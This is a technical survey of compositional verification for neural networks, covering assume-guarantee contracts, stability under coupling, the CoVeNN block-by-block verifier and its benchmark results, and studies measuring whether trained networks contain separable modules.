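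Improving one part of a system can make the whole system worse. *Fixes That Fail* (2021) shows that improving one model can harm the models that use its output, even after developers retrain those models. When the accuracy of a two-stage system drops, developers may not have to retrain both stages if they know which one is responsible. *Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling* (2025) splits the total error into a share from each stage.

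### When parts form a loop

The sequential rule needs a first part whose assumption concerns only the outside world, and a loop has no such part. Stark described this circular dependence. For example, two parts may have the same contract: if the input is at most 1, the output is at most 1. A part that copies its input to its output satisfies this contract. If two such parts are connected in a circle, the value 5 can circulate forever. Neither part breaks its contract, because neither ever receives an input of at most 1.

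One repair is to state the requirements in terms of time steps. Each part's first output must be at most 1, and if its inputs have been at most 1 up to step t, its output at step t + 1 must be at most 1. The bound then follows by induction. All outputs are at most 1 at the start. If they have been at most 1 up to some step, so have the inputs, because each input is the other part's output, and therefore the next outputs are at most 1. Two parts that copy their inputs with a one-step delay meet the second requirement, but they fail the first if they start by outputting 5.

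In 1981, Misra and Chandy used induction over time to reason about parts that depend on one another, according to a survey of such rules in *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022). The induction works only if each part's guarantee relies on the other parts' earlier behavior. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) avoids circular reasoning by ensuring that no part needs to assume anything about another part's next state. Capucci and Myers give a general rule for parts with an internal state in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026). For each part, one chooses a set of safe states, then proves that any permitted input takes a safe state to another safe state and that every safe state gives a permitted output. One then checks that, given how the parts are connected,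 their guarantees and whatever is known about outside inputs imply every part's assumption. The rule covers both chains and loops because each part's output depends only on its current state, so an input can affect only later outputs.

In continuous time there is no next step, and a correct start does not ensure that a contract survives feedback. In *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties*, Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud (2024) give an example in which a value x starts at 0 and grows at a rate equal to the cube root of the input. This system satisfies the contract that x stays at 0 as long as the input is 0. If x is fed back as its own input, it can still stay at 0, but it can also follow x = (2t/3)^(3/2), which starts at 0, obeys the same equation and reaches 1 after 1.5 units of time. The contract allows this because its guarantee may end at the same moment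 as its assumption. Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud therefore require the guarantee to last slightly longer than the assumption, and prove that this stronger contract survives feedback if the guaranteed set includes its boundary.

### A car that stays on the road

The car in *Vehicle* is a complete example of such a proof with a neural network in the loop. It drives along a straight road 6 metres wide, in a crosswind that changes by at most 1 per time step, with a sensor that is wrong by at most 0.25 metres. At each step the network receives the current sensor reading s and the previous reading r, and outputs a change c in the car's sideways velocity. Its contract assumes that both readings lie within 3.25 metres of the centre and guarantees that

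|c + 2s − r| < 1.25.

The numbers come from the induction. Suppose the car's last two positions were p and then q, both within 3 metres of the centre. The readings are then within 3.25 metres, so the network's guarantee applies. The sideways movement from p to q came from the car's velocity and the wind together, so without any correction or change of wind the car would next move to q + (q − p), or 2q − p. The network adds c, which is within 1.25 of r − 2s. If the sensor were perfect, r − 2s would equal p − 2q and cancel the predicted position exactly. The sensor errors leave at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75 and the change in the wind adds at most 1. The next position is therefore less than

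1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3

metres from the centre, and the same argument applies to the following step. A car that starts at rest in the middle of the road in still air therefore never leaves it. A verifier needs to check only the contract, which involves two inputs and one output, and the rest is algebra.

The car proof has no time limit, whereas tools that analyse a network and its surroundings together usually prove safety only for a limited period. In their 2026 paper, Daggitt and colleagues completed the proof in four theorem provers and proved a comparable result for a medical device that runs in continuous time. The car proof is about a model that moves in steps, and it assumes that wind and sensor error stay within set limits. It also treats the network as a single indivisible part, because the values inside it had no meaning that could be used to write further contracts.

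### Bounds on coupling

Some properties of loops concern whether the system settles down, rather than whether it stays within fixed limits. The usual tool for showing this is a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns each state a number, much like an energy, that is zero at the resting point, positive elsewhere, and decreases over time. If such a function exists, the system returns to rest after a disturbance. In a *neural* Lyapunov function, a network computes the number and a verifier checks that it decreases.

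Parts that settle down alone may not do so together. Let two parts hold the values u and v, and let each halve its value at every step. Now connect them, so that each also adds 0.7 times the other's value:

u′ = 0.5u + 0.7v and v′ = 0.5v + 0.7u.

Starting from u = v = 1, both values grow by 20 per cent each step. With a coupling of 0.4 instead of 0.7, they shrink by 10 per cent each step.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, turn this observation into a rule for systems such as lines of vehicles. Each part i has its own Lyapunov function Vᵢ, and its next value must satisfy

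Vᵢ(next) ≤ γᵢ₁V₁ + γᵢ₂V₂ + … + γᵢₙVₙ + ψd,

where d is the size of any outside disturbance, ψ is a constant, and the coefficients γ measure how strongly each part affects part i. The rule requires the coefficients for every part to add up to at most 1 − ε, for some ε greater than 0. The reason takes two lines. Let M be the largest of the current values V. Without a disturbance, every next value is at most (γᵢ₁ + … + γᵢₙ) × M, which is at most (1 − ε) × M, so the largest value shrinks at each step. With constant disturbances it settles at or below ψd/ε, however many parts there are. A verifier can check each inequality using only one part and its neighbours.

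The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because bounds on coupling strength discard signs, much as separate ranges discard relations. If the second part in the example subtracted 0.7u instead of adding it, the pair would settle down, yet the absolute values of the coefficients would still add up to 1.2. The verifier checks a learned model of how each part behaves rather than the real system, so Zhou and colleagues add a safety margin to cover the model's error. Computing the margin requires a Lipschitz constant for the real system, which they assume is known from physics.

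Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Compositionally Verifiable Vector Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stability Analysis*, tested a related method on ten coupled oscillators with 20 variables in total, more than existing tools could handle as one system. They trained a small network for each oscillator alone, then verified bounds on the couplings. With sparse connections, they certified a region from which the whole system returns to rest, after about five hours of verification. With slightly denser connections, they could not certify any region using the same network design. Wider or deeper networks let them certify one in about ten hours, but it was smaller than the region for the sparser system.

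### Which properties carry over

Some safety claims do not fit any of these rules. Neither a pair of ReLUs nor an adder can compute an absolute value alone, but together they can, so showing that every part lacks a forbidden capability does not show that the whole network lacks it.

| Property | Does it carry over? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs stay in a permitted set | Yes | The interface conditions hold |
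| Local robustness | Yes | Part 2 tolerates every change that part 1 can pass on |
| Lipschitz bound | Yes, by multiplication | None beyond the interface conditions, but the bound may be too large to use |
| Failure rate | Yes, by addition | Testers measured each rate on the inputs the part receives in the assembled system |
| Average accuracy | No | A limited guarantee survives if the input distributions are close |
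| Contracts in a loop | Not by themselves | The start is safe and each guarantee outlasts its assumption |
| Return to rest after a disturbance | Not by itself | The couplings are weak enough |
| Absence of a capability | No | Someone has to examine the whole |

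## Benchmark experiments: proving a network safe block by block

Few researchers have applied the sequential rule to the layers of a trained network. The most direct attempt is CoVeNN, a program that Duong, Shriver, Nguyen and Dwyer describe in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*. It cuts a network into blocks of layers, leaves the proof for each block to an existing verifier, and looks for ranges of values at the cuts that let the separate proofs combine into a proof for the whole network.

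### Choosing the cuts

CoVeNN first tries to verify the whole network, and divides it only if the verifier can't handle it. It prefers to cut at the inputs of a layer, because existing verifiers readily accept blocks of that shape. It also prefers cuts that few values cross, cuts late in the network, and blocks as large as the verifier can handle.

These preferences matter most in networks with shortcuts. The image classifiers in the experiments consist of repeated groups of three layers. Each group sends its input along two paths, one with two layers and one with a single layer, and adds the results. It is better to cut between groups, where only the sum has to be carried across, than inside a group, where values from both paths do. The preferences can also conflict. A later cut makes the first block bigger, and splitting the network doesn't help if that block doesn't fit in memory.

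### Finding ranges that both blocks can live with

With the cuts in place, the verifier works from input to output. It computes a coarse range for every value at the first cut, uses those to compute the ranges at the second cut, and so on. If the ranges for the final outputs satisfy the property, the proof is complete. Usually they are too wide, so CoVeNN tries to narrow them.

Take the upper limit of one value at a cut. The verifier has already proved some coarse limit, U_proved. CoVeNN searches the permitted inputs for ones that push the value as high as possible, and records the highest result, U_found. The true maximum lies somewhere between the two. CoVeNN then proposes

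U_try = U_found + F × (U_proved − U_found),

where F is a fraction, either 1/3 or 1/2 in the experiments. Lower limits work the same way in reverse. Proposing U_found itself would be risky, because the search may have missed slightly higher values.

The verifier now tries to prove the proposed limit. If it fails, it reports how much looser the limit would have to be for the proof to succeed. CoVeNN then loosens the limit by exactly that amount, so the new limit is already proved.

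Suppose that the first block has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −3 and 3, and one output,

h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The second block computes y = 10 − h, and the property is that y is always positive. For the coarse range, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each lie between −6 and 6, so each ReLU outputs at most 6 and h is at most 12. This bound allows y = −2, so it can't show whether the property holds. The highest value a search finds is h = 6, for instance at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0. With F = 1/3, CoVeNN's proposed limit for h is 6 + (12 − 6)/3 = 8.

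To check the proposal, the verifier can use the fact that ReLU(s) is at most s/2 + 3 when s lies between −6 and 6. Adding this bound for the two ReLUs cancels x₂ and gives

h ≤ x₁ + 6 ≤ 9.

A verifier that stops there has proved only that h ≤ 9, so CoVeNN loosens the proposed limit from 8 to 9. The second block then gives y ≥ 1, which proves the property. With time to split on the signs of both sums, the verifier could have proved that h ≤ 6, but proving this property doesn't require such a tight limit.

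(The paper's own small example, with its ranges of ±3 and ±5, is only illustrative. Its stated factor of one half would give ±3.5 and ±7.)

CoVeNN does this at every cut, then tries the last block again. It repeats the whole pass up to four times, working on a fixed number of the widest ranges at each cut.

### Why the answer can be trusted, and when there is none

Sampling is only used to choose which limits to try. Every range used in the final proof is itself proved, so the conclusion follows from the sequential rule. Tightening a range at an early cut can't invalidate a later range, because giving a block fewer possible inputs can't produce new outputs.

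The argument assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes, because a wrong answer from the verifier could make CoVeNN's result wrong too. One of the two verifiers in the experiments, NeuralSAT, came fourth in the 2023 verification competition, which its developers blame on implementation bugs that made it give wrong answers. They have since fixed those bugs, and the tool came second in 2024 and 2025.

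CoVeNN returns either "proved" or "unknown". It never reports a violation, because the earlier blocks may be unable to produce the interface values that break the last block's contract. Duong and colleagues suggest using such values to choose which ranges to tighten next, but CoVeNN doesn't do this yet.

### The experiment

Duong and colleagues wanted problems too hard for existing verifiers, so they trained seven networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. Four are classifiers with 6, 12, 18 or 36 groups of layers. The other three are *variational autoencoders*, which compress an image into a smaller set of numbers and then reconstruct it. The autoencoders suit the method because they narrow in the middle, from eight or sixteen channels of values to one.

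Each network had 20 properties to verify. For the classifiers, these were ordinary local robustness properties. For the autoencoders, each property required every pixel of the reconstruction to stay within a set distance of the original image under any change to the input pixels within a small limit. Each problem had a time limit of one hour on a single 24-gigabyte GPU.

The table gives the number of properties proved out of 20. Both CoVeNN columns use NeuralSAT as the verifier, and "coarse" means that CoVeNN stopped after computing the first ranges.

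| Network | Layers | NeuralSAT alone | α,β-CROWN alone | CoVeNN, coarse | CoVeNN, full | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, base | 20 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 1 or 2 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| ResNet6 | 20 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| ResNet12 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| ResNet18 | 56 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 18 | 2 |
| ResNet36 | 110 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 | 3 |
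| Total (of 140) | | 14 | 11 | 45 | 95 | |

### Where the gain comes from

The paper's main claim is that CoVeNN verifies "nearly 7 times more problems" than the best existing tools, 95 against 14. That ratio depends heavily on the choice of problems. Duong and colleagues deliberately picked networks too big for the other tools, and a set with more small networks would have given a smaller ratio.

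Most of CoVeNN's gain comes from needing less GPU memory. ResNet6 fits on the GPU whole, so CoVeNN left it uncut and proved 11 properties, the same number as NeuralSAT alone. In a separate test with ten properties per network, the two proved equal numbers up to nine groups, the most that NeuralSAT could fit on the GPU. CoVeNN still proved seven properties at 12 groups, eight at 18 and six at 36. Duong and colleagues also tried using the computer's main memory for problems that had overflowed the GPU, but either the operating system stopped the verifiers or a single pass of coarse bounds took more than half an hour.

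CoVeNN cuts a network only after the verifier has failed on the whole network, so the experiments don't test the enormous time savings that case counting predicts. A test would need to take networks that the verifier can finish whole, cut them, and compare the times with and without cutting.

Cutting alone produced 31 of the 81 extra proofs, and the other 50 also needed the refined ranges. Refinement made no difference on ResNet12 or ResNet36, but it doubled the count on ResNet18 and produced every one of the extra proofs on the autoencoders. On the base autoencoder, CoVeNN tightened about 91 per cent of the ranges at the cut, by 31 per cent on average. On ResNet18, tightening only 6 per cent of them by about 5 per cent was enough for nine more proofs, so a proof can apparently depend on just a few of the values at the cut.

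Trying to tighten more ranges isn't always better. CoVeNN proved 83 properties with 64 values per pass and 95 with 128, but only 91 or 92 with 256, because checking so many proposals often used up the hour. Changing the fraction F from 1/3 to 1/2 altered the count by only one.

The choice of verifier mattered more. CoVeNN proved 95 properties with NeuralSAT and 59 with α,β-CROWN. Most of the difference came from the autoencoders, where it proved 44 with NeuralSAT and 10 with α,β-CROWN, compared with 51 and 49 on the classifiers. Duong and colleagues attribute the gap to a type of layer, used to enlarge images, that several of α,β-CROWN's optimisations don't support. They also concede that they didn't tune α,β-CROWN's settings as its developers would.

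No tool settled the remaining 42 properties under any setting. Nine of them concern ResNet6, where memory was not the obstacle, so the usual difficulty of verification remains even without a memory problem. Some of the 42 may be false. The experiments found no counterexample to any of them, but CoVeNN would not have reported one.

The networks are also small by current standards. ResNet36 has 110 layers, but only about 706,000 parameters.

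### Proofs that cannot be reused

CoVeNN doesn't give engineers a stock of checked parts, each with a contract that holds in any network that uses it. Its blocks are stretches of consecutive layers with no identifiable job, and the ranges at each cut cover only the values produced by slight variations of one photograph. Each new photograph needs new ranges and new proofs for every block.

Earlier work got closer to reusable contracts by dividing up the task instead of the network's layers. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2021), Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues trained a controller for a small self-driving car in simulation and verified it on five kinds of track segment. The result covers every track made of those segments, in any order. Such a proof only works if the car leaves each segment in a state from which it can safely enter any other.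 This contract has a plain physical meaning and can be reused for any new track made of the same segments.

Prophecy, a tool from 2019, divides a network at a layer but takes its interface statements from training data. It records which ReLUs in one hand-picked layer are active and looks for activity patterns that occur with a particular output. According to Duong and colleagues, the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of units, and its published results cover only small networks such as ACAS Xu.

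### Other answers to a shortage of hardware

If memory is the main obstacle, a verifier could also spread the network over several GPUs without splitting the proof into blocks. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin do this with two GPUs, each of which stores half of every layer's weights. The GPUs assemble a layer's full weights just before they need them and discard them right after. The arithmetic doesn't change, so the bounds are bit-for-bit identical to those from a single GPU. Peak memory fell by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks.

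Vorobyov and Ilyushin decided against giving each GPU its own block of layers because their bounding method works backwards from the output through every layer in one pass, so the GPUs would have had to keep sending each other weights. CoVeNN avoids this traffic by not using a single pass, but at each cut it keeps only the ranges of the values and loses the relations between them.

A second method in the same paper gives an idea of how serious such a loss can be. It divides the calculation itself between the GPUs, and in one test it cut peak memory from about 27 gigabytes to 13.5. But it has to use plain interval bounds for some units inside the network. On networks with four layers of 256 units, the final bounds were off by between about 2.5 and 5.6. With six layers, they were off by 750 or more. The bounds were still correct, but far too wide to be useful. This helps explain why CoVeNN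 makes as few cuts as it can.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin's method divides the weights among GPUs, but not the adjustable constants that the verifier keeps for each unit. Those constants take up most of the memory once the verifier starts splitting cases, so CoVeNN is still useful. In principle, one could use both methods by cutting the network into blocks and then spreading each block over several GPUs.

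Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, verify networks on Ising machines, special hardware that searches for the best setting of many two-way switches. The number of switches is limited, so one of their options is to split the network. An ordinary computer finds ranges for the outputs of the early layers, and the Ising machine checks only the later layers. This resembles CoVeNN's coarse step without the refinement, and it has the same drawback that a failed check may come from interface values that never occur.

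Duong has moved on to other matters for now. The two 2026 papers on Duong's publication list deal with other kinds of robustness.

### Checking only the later layers

Leaving the early layers out of the proof can reduce the work further. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) lists this as one way to make verification scale. The method extracts the sub-network connected to a *latent representation*, a compressed description of the input that a network has learned, and verifies that sub-network separately.

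Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, did this for changes that are hard to express in pixels. They wanted to prove, for example, that a classifier gives the same answer when a head faces the other way or a traffic sign tilts. Previous researchers had attached an image generator to the front of the classifier and verified the two together, much as in the taxiway problem above. The verifier must then analyze both networks, and good generators are large.

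Hanspal and Lomuscio split the classifier into early layers, which turn the image into a list of features, and a final part, which turns the features into a class. They attach a small, invertible network to the early layers to translate the features into a latent representation. The verifier can run this network backwards to recover the features that match a set of latent values, then pass them through the final part, so the calculation doesn't include the early layers or the generator.

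In one experiment they took pairs of face images that differed in which way the head faced, and drew a straight line between the latent representations of each pair. The property was that the classifier gives the same answer all along the line. They ran 100 such checks with each method:

| Method | Proved | Violated | Undecided | Average time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized generator plus whole classifier | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22 seconds |
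| Large generator plus whole classifier | 0 | 42 | 58 | – |
| Final part only (four choices of cut) | 88 to 99 | 1 to 12 | 0 | 0.4 to 2.7 seconds |

The saving in time is real, but the counts of proofs are not strictly comparable. Each method learns its own latent representation, so corresponding lines cover different images. The lines also cover very little of the latent space. When Hanspal and Lomuscio let all the latent values vary at once, they could prove fewer than 10 per cent of the properties, even for changes of at most 0.01.

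Violations also need checking, because the verifier finds them as latent values, not images. When Hanspal and Lomuscio turned these values back into images, only 34 per cent of the face images and 85 per cent of the traffic sign images fooled the classifier. A short search starting from each failed image raised the figures to 100 per cent for faces and 92 per cent for traffic signs.

The larger problem is the assumption made where the network is cut. The proof covers every image whose features fall in the chosen set, but nobody has proved that all images of a turned head have such features. Hanspal and Lomuscio tested this by measuring how far the latent representations of images with intermediate poses lay from the line. Most lay close to it, which is encouraging, but this is only evidence from samples. In contract terms, they proved the second part's contract and tested its assumption without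 proving it.

They acknowledge the objection that the network under test helps define its own test. They reply that one can regard the early layers and the extra network together as just another tool for describing images, like the separate encoder in the earlier approach. This is a fair defence of how they state the property, but the early layers still do part of the classifying, and the check can miss a fault there. For example, in the classifier that an attacker has trained to read a stop sign with a yellow note as a speed limit, the early layers might give that sign the features of a speed-limit sign. The final part would then classify those features correctly, and every proof about it would remain true. CoVeNN's proofs do cover the early layers, which is a large part of why they require more computation.

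## Measurements: whether trained networks contain separable modules

CoVeNN's layer blocks need new proofs for every photograph. A contract for a functional module could be more useful. If part of a driving network tracked how sharply the road bends, engineers could write its contract in terms of roads, prove it once and use it for every image. Engineers can build such modules into a network before training. Ordinary training doesn't require a network to form them, so researchers have to measure whether a trained network has any.

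### Connections inside and between clusters

The oldest of these measurements uses only the weights. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, turn a network into a graph in which each neuron is a point and each connection is a line as strong as the absolute value of its weight. They divide the neurons into k clusters and score the division by its *normalised cut*:

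n-cut = W(X₁)/vol(X₁) + W(X₂)/vol(X₂) + … + W(X_k)/vol(X_k).

W(X) is the total strength of the connections that leave cluster X, and vol(X) is the total strength of the connections at the neurons in X. A connection inside X counts twice in vol(X) because both its ends are in X. The n-cut divided by k is roughly the share of connection strength that crosses from one cluster to another.

Suppose a network has two clusters. The connections inside each cluster have a total strength of 9, and those between the clusters have a total strength of 2. For each cluster, W is 2 and vol is 2 × 9 + 2 = 20. The n-cut is therefore 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2, and 10 per cent of the network's total connection strength runs between the clusters. Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, so Filan and colleagues use *spectral clustering*, a standard approximation that places strongly connected neurons near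 each other in a space of a few dimensions and then groups neighbours.

Any uneven set of weights will form clusters of some kind, so they also randomly shuffle the weights within each layer and score the shuffled copies in the same way.

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which this paper replaced, gives the results that are easiest to interpret. It covers small networks that recognise handwritten digits, after *pruning*, here the deletion of 90 per cent of the weights. When the networks were divided into four clusters, about 50 per cent of the connection strength crossed between clusters, compared with 51 per cent in the shuffled copies. In seven of the ten networks, the share was lower than in all 320 of that network's shuffled copies. Untrained, unpruned networks had a share of about 57 to 61 per cent, but pruning explains most of the fall, since the share was also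 down to 51 per cent in the shuffled copies. *Dropout*, a training method that switches off random neurons at each step, lowered the share to 46 per cent. The paper concluded that the networks were "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

Large image classifiers divided into 12 clusters gave similar results in 2021. The share of connection strength that crossed between clusters was 65 per cent for VGG-16 and 68 per cent for its shuffled copies. For ResNet-50, the figures were 34.4 and 34.9 per cent. Each network had a lower share than all 100 of its shuffled copies, so the difference is statistically reliable, but it is far too small to help with checking the clusters separately. If a third or more of the connection strength crosses between clusters, the contract for a cluster has to describe much of the rest of the network.

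The number of clusters also matters. With two clusters, only about 17 per cent of the connection strength in the digit networks ran between clusters, but none of the networks divided more cleanly than its shuffled copies. Presumably the best way to make two clusters is to cut between layers, which works about as well in a shuffled network.

Two further experiments suggest that the slight clustering reflects what a network has learned. Filan and colleagues trained networks on images of random noise with random labels. Networks that couldn't learn the labels were no more clustered than their shuffled copies, but all ten that memorised a smaller set without dropout were more clustered than theirs. The researchers also squeezed two digits into one image and trained networks to give the last digit of their sum. A network can do part of this task separately for each half of the image. After pruning,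 about 71 per cent of the connection strength crossed between clusters, against 77 per cent in the shuffled copies. When both halves always showed the same digit and the network only had to name it, the figures were 74 and 75 per cent.

### Modules that single neurons hide

Clustering puts each neuron in exactly one cluster, so it can miss a module that is spread over many neurons. For example, a network might represent the bend in the road, b, and the traffic, v, in a layer with two neurons. One neuron has the value b + v and the other b − v. Neither is specialised, and removing either one damages both signals. But the sum of the neurons is 2b and their difference is 2v, so a simple change of coordinates separates the signals completely.

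Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, search for such changes of coordinates. For a layer whose neurons have the values h, they train a matrix Q so that

z = Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_rest].

The block z_A should contain what the network needs for one function, z_B what it needs for another, and z_rest everything else. The comparison covers three kinds of matrix. The most restricted kind can only reorder the neurons, so it finds a module only if the module consists of whole neurons. A rotation can also mix neurons while keeping all distances the same. The most flexible kind is any invertible matrix that doesn't stretch some directions far more than others.

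Saha and colleagues' strictest test borrows *double dissociation* from neuroscience, where damage to one brain region impairs one ability and spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse. They trained recurrent networks, which feed their values back into themselves at every time step, on 11 tasks from neuroscience. One task requires responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another asks which of two overlapping stimuli is stronger. They set z_A or z_B to zero at every step, converted the result back into neuron values and measured how well the network still did each task. They scored the damage with an index that rises when it is selective and falls when it spreads to the other task.

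A less demanding test for pretrained image classifiers used images of the same scenes in different artistic styles. It compared each image's nearest neighbours in the content block with those in the style block. The style ratio in the table below is the share of style-block neighbours that have the image's style, divided by the same share for content-block neighbours. A ratio of 1 means no separation. The content ratio works the same way.

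| Measure | Whole neurons | Rotation | Flexible matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissociation index, recurrent network with tanh units | 0.00 to 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Style ratio, Swin-Base image classifier | 1.1 | 7.2 | 16.1 |
| Content ratio, Swin-Base image classifier | 1.0 | 2.6 | 5.3 |

Earlier researchers had concluded from single neurons that networks with tanh units (a smooth S-shaped alternative to ReLUs) had no modules. The same analysis on networks with softplus units gave an index of 0.59 for whole neurons, so the choice of unit strongly affects what one can find without changing coordinates. In language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, grammar and meaning also separated better with a rotation or a flexible matrix than with whole neurons. ResNets were the main exception among the image classifiers, because style was hard to recover from any block.

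These results suggest that the clustering studies were somewhat too pessimistic, but they don't come close to providing a list of parts that one could check. Saha and colleagues removed blocks only in the recurrent networks. In the vision and language models, they showed that the information is separable but left it to later work to test, for example, whether removing the content block stops a network from recognising objects. They also separated only two functions at a time, and the leftover block still contained information relevant to the tasks.

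A block of z is also not yet a sub-network, because ReLUs act on individual neurons and can mix what the change of coordinates has separated. Before the ReLUs, the neurons b + v and b − v sum to 2b, which depends only on the bend. With b = 1 and no traffic, the ReLUs output 1 and 1, and the sum is still 2b. With b = 1 and v = 3, they output 4 and 0, so the sum is 4 and now depends on the traffic too. Saha and colleagues found that grammar and meaning remained separable at every layer of a language model, but this doesn't establish that the calculations between the layers are separate. A verifier has to follow those calculations through all the neurons involved.

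### One component for each class

An obvious way to divide a classifier into modules is to have one for each class. According to *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (Ngo, Hassan and colleagues, 2024), Pan and Rajan began this line of work in 2020. They compared how neurons respond to examples of a class and to other examples, then used the result to split a trained network into yes-or-no classifiers whose outputs are combined by voting.

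Modules extracted in this way tend to be large and nearly identical. Ngo and colleagues tried GradSplitter, a later extraction method, on a VGG16 network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The average module contained 59 per cent of the network's weights, and two modules shared on average 55 per cent of the network's weights. Classifiers rebuilt from the modules were about as accurate as the original network on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, their accuracy was 47 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for the original.

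Accuracy is a weak test of whether the modules still do what the network did. Most inputs are easy, and two classifiers can agree on all of those but disagree on close calls. If 20 per cent of inputs are close calls and the classifiers disagree on a tenth of them, they still agree on 98 per cent of inputs.

Lee, Baek-Ryun Seong and colleagues therefore concentrate on the close calls in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*. The *decision boundary* of a classifier is the set of inputs at which an arbitrarily small change can alter its answer. A network counts as decomposable if one can find a component for each class such that:

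- near the decision boundary, the assembled components disagree with the original network on at most 10 per cent of inputs;
- for any two components, the units they share make up at most 50 per cent of the units that belong to either;
- each component omits at least 30 per cent of the network's units.

Lee and colleagues chose the percentages for their experiments. All three conditions are necessary, because fourteen complete copies of a network would agree with it perfectly, and fourteen tiny fragments would be completely distinct.

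Each component starts as a copy of the network, with one copy per class. The copy for class k outputs two numbers, the network's score for k and its highest score for any other class. The assembled classifier picks the class whose component gives its own class the highest score, so at this stage it matches the original network exactly. A training procedure then finds a set of units to switch off in each copy, without changing the weights.

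The procedure trains on ordinary inputs and on inputs close to the boundary. Lee and colleagues produce the second kind by searching for a changed input that gets a different answer, then repeatedly halving the gap between it and the original input while keeping the two answers different. They can't compute distances to the boundary for the final test, so they take the 20 per cent of inputs with the smallest *margin*, the difference between the two highest scores.

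### From disagreement to errors

The study includes a theorem about the *confusion matrix*, a table that records how often inputs with each correct label receive each predicted label. Suppose that the assembled components disagree with the original network on at most a share ε of the inputs near the boundary. If C is the original's confusion matrix for those inputs, and C′ is the matrix for the components, then adding up the absolute differences between all their entries gives

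‖C′ − C‖₁ ≤ 2ε.

Whenever the two classifiers disagree on an input, that input moves from one cell of the table to another. One cell loses 1/n, where n is the number of inputs, and the other gains 1/n, so each disagreement adds at most 2/n to the total difference. There are at most εn disagreements, so the total is at most 2ε. It can be smaller because some moves cancel out.

With ε = 0.1 the limit is 0.2. If the classifiers also disagree away from the boundary, on a share δ of all inputs, they disagree on at most a share ε + δ overall. Lee and colleagues measured only the part near the boundary.

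The theorem lets an engineer translate error rates between the original network and its components, but it does not identify the inputs on which the two disagree. A property that must hold for every input could fail on exactly those few inputs, so a proof about the components would not cover the original network. Hadad and colleagues prove a stronger link between a circuit and its network, which holds for every input in a region.

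### One success in four

Lee and colleagues tested a small version of the language model BERT on sorting short descriptions of things into 14 classes (DBPedia) and news items into four (AG News). They also tested two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, on CIFAR-10. For comparison, they ran several pruning methods on the DBPedia network. *Structured* pruning removes whole units, and *unstructured* pruning removes individual weights.

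| Task and method | Disagreement near the boundary | Largest overlap | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia, learned selection of units | 5.2% | 36% | Yes |
| AG News, learned selection of units | 21% | 40% | No |
| DBPedia, unstructured pruning (Wanda) | 1.0% | 99% | No |
| DBPedia, structured pruning (Wanda) | 38% | 99% | No |
| DBPedia, structured pruning (mutual information) | 35% | 87% | No |

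The unstructured method's sub-networks agreed with the original network almost perfectly, but only because they were nearly the same for every class. The image classifiers failed in every setting. Changes that lowered their disagreement with the original network raised the overlap between sub-networks, and vice versa. Lee and colleagues think that image classifiers spread the evidence for a class over features that many classes share, whereas BERT keeps more of it in separate units.

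There isn't enough evidence for that contrast. Only one of the two language tasks passed, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the two differ in vocabulary and subject as well as in the number of classes. The vision results all come from one set of images. The components also consist of whole units or single weights, so the test can't detect modules like those Saha and colleagues found by changing coordinates.

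Lee and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to allow for sampling error in the DBPedia result. This raises the estimate from 5.2 to 6.4 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, still well below the limit. However, the bound is for inputs with small margins, and the paper's theorem applies it to inputs within a fixed distance of the boundary without proving that the two groups are the same.

An overlap of 36 per cent is also weak evidence of separation, because random components of the same size would overlap almost as much. The DBPedia components each keep half of the network's units. Two random halves would, on average, share a quarter of all units and cover three quarters between them, which is an overlap of 33 per cent. In the DBPedia pair with the largest overlap, more than half of one component's units also belong to the other. The study shows that a network can give nearly the same answers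 using a different half of its units for each class, but not that it contains fourteen parts that work independently.

### When a component and the whole disagree

The result for a single component can differ greatly from the result for the assembled classifier. Lee and colleagues also tested each DBPedia component on its own near the boundary. The best component disagreed with the original on 1.7 per cent of cases, the median one on 6.8 per cent and the worst on 51 per cent. Someone who checked the components one at a time would have rejected the worst one, although the assembled classifier passed.

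Lee and colleagues explain that the other components can make up for such errors. Suppose the component for class A gives A a score of 3 and the best other class a score of 4. By itself, it classifies the input as "not A". But if no other component gives its own class a score above 2, the assembled classifier still picks A.

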